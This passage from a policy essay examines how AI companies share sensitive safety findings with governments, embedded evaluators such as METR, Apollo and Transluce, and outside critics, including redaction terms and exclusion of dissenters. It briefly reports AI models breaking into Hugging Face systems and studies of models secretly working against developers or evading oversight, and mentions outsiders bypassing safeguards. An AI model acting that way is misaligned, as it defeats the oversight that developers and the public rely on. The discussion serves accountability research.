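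Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The companies had released several models on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's early access to Astra fits that policy if American officials had already tested the model. It is less clear whether the policy explains Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic's stated reason was that only American organisations had that model.

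The White House then reversed the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In a speech in October, Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list them all, which leaves open whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The public also does not know whether the American framework limits sharing with allies, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*.

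The American policy has a sensible purpose. A government that learns of a new way to attack its power stations will want to protect them before it tells anyone else, and each additional country told makes a leak more likely. A delay of a few weeks would do Britain little harm if the developer also delayed the release. But if the model goes on sale before AISI has seen it, attackers can use it against British hospitals before British testers have had a chance to examine it. The United States could also miss a flaw that its own testers overlooked but that AISI, which has far more money than CAISI, might have found.

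Restricting foreign access also does less to contain a danger than it seems to. Chatham House argues that tighter controls on valuable technology will not fully prevent its spread, and that a check just before release does not slow the research that produced the model. A country that loses access also has more reason to build its own models and keep its findings secret. A government could then treat every warning from a company as a national advantage, which would bring back the rivalry that made companies reluctant to warn one another.

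Britain could try to secure its access by law. Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would have given AISI a legal claim to test Claude Opus 5.5 but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone in Britain.

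## The case for vetted outsiders who publish a redacted report

A government that receives a confidential warning does not have to tell the public, and the US testing centre stopped publishing its reviews of AI models in June 2026. Some people therefore want independent assessors to examine a company's sensitive evidence and publish their conclusions. The company could remove passages that would help criminals or rivals, but readers would no longer depend entirely on the company's own account.

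In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything that matters for safety, because malicious people could use some of it and some is commercially sensitive. So it gave a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, nearly the same access as its employees. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared this to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike banks, however, AI companies choose who inspects them.

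*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, along with their conclusions. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. Readers would still have to trust that the assessors weren't lying, but they could judge the hard scientific questions for themselves. They could also tell a thorough assessor from one who was too friendly to the company. Cotra expects rival companies to benefit too, since they find it socially and legally awkward to exchange details in private and so mostly learn about one another's safety methods from published documents.

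An assessor with private access can also catch mistakes that ordinary readers would miss. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) saw some of the unpublished material and found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Among other faults, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* acknowledges that it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to keep the unpublished material out of the report.

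### The dispute over editorial control

An assessor's report is worth little if the company can rewrite it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". In a public letter that month, the evaluators asked for, at a minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

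In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies still wanted strict editorial control as of 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have employees watch evaluators at work, and another would stop an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

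Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

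These answers contradict Reuters less than they seem to. One Reuters source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October, and Anthropic's answer was about its current talks. Anthropic also confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced three levels of access for outside evaluators, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact their reports. METR is at the highest level, with much broader access and similar publishing rights.

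SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level. Amodei's promise therefore covers METR but not yet SecureBio, though Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after the review. It is reasonable for Anthropic to be careful with a group it does not know well, but a right to remove secrets would be enough protection. A right to approve the whole report also lets Anthropic block a conclusion that reveals nothing secret.

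Even when assessors control the text of a report, redaction lets a company remove the reasons for their conclusion, though not change the conclusion itself. The information the company most wants to hide from rivals may also be the best evidence of how dangerous a model is.

### What the assessors may see and publish

The terms of the 2026 assessments differ a good deal.

| Assessment | What the assessors see | What the company may remove | What the assessors may say about it | What the company removed |
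|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face break-in (August) | Transcripts of the agents' work, during six days at OpenAI | Non-public information | Whether OpenAI made major redactions | Non-public information, but nothing else important to the conclusions, according to the assessors |
| METR on the speed of AI research at Anthropic (November) | Internal data, a private risk report and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
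| METR's embedded team at Anthropic (from October) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Narrowly defined kinds of information | Whether they think a redaction was justified | Work in progress |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (agreed in November) | Data and models needed to test agreed claims | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect their conclusions | Work in progress |
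| Transluce at OpenAI (agreed in November) | A handful of models and selected safety tests | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected their conclusions | Work due to start in early December |

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. They noticed gaps in the data, and the investigation grew to six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so under the original plan they would have had to draw conclusions from an incomplete record. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

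METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but admitted that in making some decisions they had considered whether developers would invite outsiders in after future incidents. An assessor can therefore soften a report even when the company has no right to demand it. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

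Cotra thought a careful reader of the report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could, even though METR did not publish the prompts or code it used.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a larger programme with four groups of assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

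Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, also says its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can spend six weeks studying a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power and equipment.

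The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because those models may be the most dangerous and the public would learn the least about them. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee could act on a warning about an internal model, but outsiders would not know whether it had received one.

### Apollo's attestation rule

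Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or if sharing it is technically infeasible. OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because it looks bad.

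OpenAI can redact parts of Apollo Research's two planned reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo is then allowed to explain how the redaction affects the conclusion and how far readers can assess it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently.

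Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitoring program for a week during training. Apollo could look for the gap in the program's records and publish what it found. If the records were unavailable, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and say it was therefore less sure how well the monitoring worked, but it could not tell readers what the engineer had said.

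The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of what happened, and a confirmed statement is stronger evidence than an informal remark. But asking for confirmation could reveal to OpenAI which employee had talked, because only a few people may have known about the problem, and OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can meet. Employees who expect this may say less. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help, though assessors would still need a way to confirm what they heard.

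### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November assessment covers whether AI is speeding up AI research, a subject on which almost all the evidence is inside the companies. If AI systems help build better AI systems, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, though Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

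METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. On 5 November, METR published the redacted version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

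Readers can best check this conclusion where it depends on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. Anthropic combines its models' results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which would mean Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one year.

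METR also published results that weaken its case. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that other ways of doing the calculation give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A sceptic who thinks the acceleration is small can argue from these figures without seeing any secret data.

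But neither the sceptic nor anyone else outside Anthropic can test some of the most important models. Three of them are unreleased and finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could explain the change as a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible, but METR did not ask to try them itself. The public has to trust METR, which in turn had to trust the scores Anthropic supplied for these models.

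METR's explanation of the acceleration requires more trust. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup in October, although Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Readers cannot check that claim because Anthropic treats its computing figures as commercially sensitive.

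METR also saw no evidence of a major obstacle, such as a shortage of data, that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of these obstacles, so readers can't judge whether a little more information might have changed METR's view again.

Some of the evidence that readers can see is weak. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the model to train.

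Mowshowitz believes the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, since METR relied on it most. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points. METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than it would like.

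### The two versions of the August report

METR published a second document the same day, which makes a better case for giving outsiders access. Anthropic had said in a public risk report in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two.

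METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate if the company's central estimate was right, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

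The difference mattered for Anthropic's safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Someone who had read only the public version could not have discovered this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information but let METR publish the criticism, which is some evidence that it did not use its redactions simply to avoid embarrassment.

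### McCandlish's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would expose commercially sensitive information and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

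It is reasonable to worry that publishing the details would give rivals a roadmap. Suppose, for example, that most of the speedup came from one way of using AI to choose experiments. A rival who read this could copy the method. Rivals already know from the published estimate that a large speedup may be possible, so the details would save them much of the work of finding out how to achieve it. METR also found it hard to describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

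But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and the company was planning to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. If a passage helps rivals and also shows that the risk is high, Anthropic has both reasons to remove it, and the public may lose the evidence it most needs.

METR had limited power to object to redactions. Under the terms of the November assessment, it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Its embedded team, which works under separate terms, can also argue publicly that a redaction was unjustified, without revealing the passage. This would put some pressure on Anthropic to redact only what it could justify.

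McCandlish said Anthropic was still weighing the decision. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Members could then compare the two versions, and rival developers would not see the redacted details unless someone leaked them.

### What a redacted report can establish

A report can help outsiders hold a company to its promises even when they can't see most of the evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said the company would soon publish its own account of where it stood under the policy. Readers can compare that account with METR's conclusions,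 and METR can say if the company has left out something important.

A finding is also more credible when it doesn't suit the company, which counts in favor of METR's criticism of the August report, since Anthropic gained nothing from it. Anthropic had more reason to welcome the estimate that progress had doubled, because Amodei had already warned that AI was speeding up research, and investors may be pleased to hear that the company is improving its models so quickly. The estimate may still be right, but Anthropic's decision to let METR publish it is not much evidence that it is.

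Reassuring reports need the most careful reading. If Transluce reports no serious problems, OpenAI's internal models might still have some, because the agreement keeps results about those models out of the report. Apollo might likewise have heard of a problem that OpenAI would not confirm. A sensible reader would first check what the assessors asked for and did not get, because a long list of refusals would make a clean report much less convincing.

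Even a good report may arrive too late. METR published its November assessment only a week after finishing the work, but its review of the risk from Anthropic's July models came out almost four months after the date it covered. By then, Anthropic had trained more capable models. Brinsa argues that as AI speeds up research, such delays take up more of the time available to intervene. Assessors who stay inside a company could at least warn its managers before publishing.

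Redactions also remove one of the benefits Cotra hoped for, which was that companies would learn enough about one another's safety methods to copy them. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That makes sense for a report on the speed of research. If a company applied the same rule to a report on how it detects misbehaving models, rivals might learn that its methods worked but not how to use them.

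Bringing in assessors also exposes the company's secrets to more people, and attackers may find an assessor easier to break into than the company. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. OpenAI will keep its embedded assessors in a secure environment on its own premises, which should reduce this risk but makes the assessors more dependent on the company.

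Readers would have less need to trust one group of assessors if a second group separately examined the same secret evidence and reached the same conclusion. OpenAI has given its four groups mostly different questions, which covers more of its work but provides fewer such checks. But METR and Apollo will both look for misbehaviour during training, so they may check some of each other's findings.

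## The case that closed channels exclude needed critics

Critics of closed channels object that whoever holds a finding decides who may examine it, so it is least likely to reach the people who would dispute it. OpenAI, for example, chose the four groups that assess it from the inside, and Anthropic decided that METR may see more than SecureBio. The critics raise the same objection to private research groups and government reviews.

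Closed channels can exclude needed critics without any dishonesty. A researcher with a dangerous result wants to show it to people who will keep it secret, and she most easily trusts those who share her view of what is dangerous. They have probably read the same papers and worked in the same places as she has, so they tend to overlook the same mistakes. When they approve the result, she may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

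Suppose, for illustration, that each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw. If they think differently and work independently, all five will miss it only about 17% of the time. If they think so alike that they all notice it or all miss it, they will miss it 70% of the time, and adding a sixth reviewer of the same kind won't help. Replacing one of them with a less skilled outsider, who has only a 20% chance of noticing the flaw but thinks independently, lowers the chance that everyone misses it to 56%. Real groups fall somewhere between these extremes.

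When researchers keep a finding secret, often the only people who can check whether it is too dangerous to publish are those who have already decided that it is. If they overestimate the danger, nobody else knows enough to correct them.

Those who hold the research leave out some people for disagreeing with them. Nobody thinks to invite others who lack standing, such as independent researchers, small universities and experts in poorer countries. Some people have access but keep their criticism to themselves because they are afraid of being cut off.

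### Choosing people who agree

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes an unusually close community. Many AI safety researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for a research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Even people who work on alignment professionally must gain "significant trust" from existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss the subject.

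Much of the money also comes from a small group of funders. Coefficient Giving, which has strong ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and METR has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and similar organisations.

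This closeness has caused some visible problems. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic work and reinvent existing methods. Another team has a more serious complaint about studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers. Most of these studies come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expected very powerful AI soon. The team worries that these researchers read too much into what the models do, and compares them with those who studied language in apes 50 years ago.

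But the article gives no example of a group that turned someone away because of their opinions. Altair prefers people he knows because it saves time, and friends can disagree fiercely. Shared employers and donors are also weak evidence, since few people know how to test advanced models and many of them learned it in the same places. The evidence supports a weaker complaint, that groups choose people they know, who are more likely than strangers to share their assumptions.

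A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. This standard affected what staff could say in public, not who could read internal work, but it still means that outsiders who judge OpenAI's research by its publications see a biased sample.

### People without standing

Universities used to build many of the largest AI models, so academics could examine them without asking permission. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that academic laboratories' share of the models using the most computing power fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. Academics who need computing power often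 have to get it through partnerships with companies, which Tech Policy Press says affects the questions they ask.

When a company releases a model, outsiders study it eagerly. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers about BERT and related models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Many of the researchers who wrote them would have had no chance of joining a private group at Google.

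Even access to companies' programmes for outside researchers can depend on connections. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported a strong impression that people who knew OpenAI employees were more likely to get into its programmes, and that applicants without contacts sometimes heard nothing. These impressions came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who admitted that the sample was skewed towards people who had chosen to do safety research. It left out people whom the obstacles had put off, so the problem could be worse than it looked. The paper also reviewed the policies of seven AI companies, which Stanford's AI institute, HAI, summarised as "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome".

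Private research may also make independent safety work less useful. Outsiders who can't see what companies know may spend a year on a problem the companies have already solved, or study a weakness that newer models no longer have. Independent researchers have debated whether this is already happening, but without counting wasted projects. Some have suggested that several safety laboratories run a shared private research space, which outsiders could join without becoming employees if they signed a nondisclosure agreement and accepted limits on publishing. Most academics need publications to get jobs, so the space might attract only a few independent researchers, and each of them would add to the risk of a leak.

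People in poorer countries may know things that a company's usual experts do not. Longpre and colleagues cite research by Zheng-Xin Yong and others on weaknesses in AI models that appear when people use languages with little training text. Many speakers of these languages live in poorer countries, and an AI company that looks for trusted reviewers in California is unlikely to meet them. But Yong was at Brown University, so his research is better evidence for testing neglected languages than for any particular way of choosing reviewers.

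### The Bletchley guest list

The best-known protest about who gets invited concerned the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Matt Clifford, one of its planners, said it would have about 100 guests because the venue was small and the government wanted a focused meeting. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he expected the guests to be split roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society.

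Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023) recounts in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that they included Amnesty International and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. They called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on remote dangers while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. They wanted those most exposed to such harms to take part on equal terms.

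The organisers did invite some of their critics. The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, all of which have criticised AI companies. AI Now also signed the letter of protest. The dispute was therefore mostly about how many critics got in and who set the agenda. Twenty of the 40 industry and related organisations on the list had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

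Bletchley was also a meeting about policy, so it is weak evidence on whether closed groups miss scientific errors. A union official might miss the flaw in a training method, but she could well ask why the group was studying that method instead of the software that selects which workers to dismiss.

Because the government published its list, anyone can count the attendees. No comparable count for private AI research groups has turned up. One would be hard to make at Conjecture, for example, whose rules let only a project's members see who knows its secrets. Even a complete membership list would omit the people a group had refused or never considered, and critics would need to know about them to show that the group was favoring its friends.

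### Fear of losing access

Evaluators inside a company can criticise it, but they may want the company to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury said that evaluators' privileged access "comes at a cost". In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, she explained that as long as there are no agreed standards, companies control the access evaluators depend on, which gives them leverage over what evaluators report. She thinks evaluators understand this even when nobody says it. In a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, she also objected that companies write their own tests and grade themselves.

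Unspoken pressure is not documented, so most of the evidence for it has to come from evaluators themselves. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "you have to stay on their good side" because companies give access voluntarily. He thinks this dependence also explains why evaluators get so little time and such limited use of the models.

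The most detailed admission comes from METR, which studied early in 2026 whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with companies affected how it designed and carried out the study. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main question. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Any company could withdraw without readers finding out, so a fifth might have started and left.

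Some of this is ordinary caution, since a writer with no ties to the companies might also drop a weak claim. The companies had no approval rights over the report, and METR stands by its conclusions. But because the report avoids comparisons, it doesn't show regulators or customers which company is the least careful, which they would very much like to know.

Employees have more to lose. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three of them in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders don't have the evidence to settle it. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, the firings have made evaluators' work harder, whatever OpenAI's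 reason was. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

People who test public models without an invitation have similar worries. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account without explanation after the artist found that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. They add that fear may lead researchers to choose tamer subjects or share their results only with close contacts. Sharing results this way can create new closed circles among the people whom companies have left out.

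### Errors that outsiders found

The critics' case would be much stronger with an example of a closed AI group that refused to show a finding to someone who would have caught a mistake in it. No clear example has come to light, but this is only weak evidence against the critics, because mistakes in secret findings usually stay secret too.

A case from food science is similar. Brian Wansink, a famous professor at Cornell University, published popular studies of how people eat. In late 2016 a few researchers elsewhere began pointing out errors in them. Cornell examined four of his papers and announced in April 2017 that it had found no misconduct. The critics kept checking and found problems in dozens of studies. Cornell then opened a formal investigation, which concluded in 2018 that Wansink had misreported data and used problematic statistics, among other faults. By then he had retracted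 15 papers and corrected another 15, according to BuzzFeed News' *Scientists Demand To See Cornell's Brian Wansink Misconduct Investigation*. Wansink denied any fraud.

Cornell had better access than Wansink's critics, who mostly worked from what he had published, but it also had an obvious reason to want good news about a star professor. The critics succeeded because they could read his papers without his permission. If he had been able to choose his readers, he would almost certainly have left these critics out.

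Outsiders have found many ways past the safeguards of public AI models. They have also shown that customers could remove a model's safety training through companies' fine-tuning services. The companies' own testers presumably missed some of these flaws, though a company might have known about a flaw and released the model anyway. As with Wansink, the outsiders needed no invitation, because they could use the models themselves.

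### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of closed channels can answer that careful holders of sensitive research do invite critics. METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report after Anthropic let it read the private version. METR also describes an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's new terms for assessors too weak but calls the four groups it picked credible.

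These invited critics mostly ask whether a company has good evidence for its claims. They generally share its belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that careful testing helps. Someone who thinks the danger overblown, or who thinks nobody should build such models, would ask other questions. A few invited people may also be unable to read everything. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) uses this to question how complete the investigation was. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

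Companies can also ignore the critics they invite. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model even though some of its expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off". OpenAI later admitted that this was the wrong call, as quoted in CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits*.

Another reply is that larger groups are more likely to leak. This is a good reason to keep a group small, but not to fill it with allies, since a group of ten can give two of its places to opponents without growing. The harder problem is that some opponents object to the secrecy itself. A person who believes the public has a right to know about a danger may feel obliged to reveal it. So whoever holds the research has good reason to exclude people who won't keep it secret, but much less reason to exclude someone who accepts the secrecy and thinks the finding is wrong.

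Technology might let more people test a model without learning its secrets. *Position* (2025) discusses cryptography and special hardware that could keep a company's model secret from the evaluator and the evaluator's test questions secret from the company. This would help an outsider measure how often a model gives dangerous answers. It would be less helpful to an outsider who suspects the company is asking the wrong question, because she needs to read the company's reasoning.

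Defenders can also say that outsiders are free to criticise whatever companies publish. Brinsa criticised METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, but addressed only the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. Anyone who follows Leake's advice to publish almost nothing cannot make this argument.

### Proposed remedies

A group could reserve places for opponents. In the earlier example of the false test reports, the company could give one place to a researcher who suspects that its model has only learned to hide the problem. The company should not select the critic itself, because it could pick a mild one and then claim to have consulted its opponents. Other critics could nominate her instead, and the group could let her attach a dissent to its conclusions. She would have to accept confidentiality, and some critics would refuse because it may limit what they can later say in public. AI Now's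 signature on the Bletchley letter suggests that a few reserved places will not satisfy people who object to the whole agenda.

Longpre and colleagues would rather have universities or other independent bodies decide who gets access. Each body would approve its own researchers and answer for any misuse. Meta has tried something similar with data from its social media platforms, using the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The approach also spares companies the work of reading applications. But Longpre and colleagues concede that it fails if companies accept only a few partner bodies or avoid the more critical ones.

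A government could prevent that by licensing the bodies itself. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would create licensed organisations to check whether AI companies meet safety standards. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that this would build expertise outside the companies, where there is now little. California passed two laws on such organisations in September, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom developed the idea, fears that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue would start "rubber-stamping". A licence only partly solves this, because companies may still be able to choose the most lenient licensed organisation.

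Licensed evaluators would also need a right of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

Longpre and colleagues propose an appeals process for people whom a company has refused or suspended. The company would publish its criteria, answer within a fixed time and give its reasons, and ideally an independent body would review the decision. When they wrote, they could find an appeals process for suspended accounts at only three of the seven companies. An appeal would help an applicant who heard nothing because she had no contacts, but not someone who doesn't know there is a finding to ask about, as is normal with Conjecture's secret projects.

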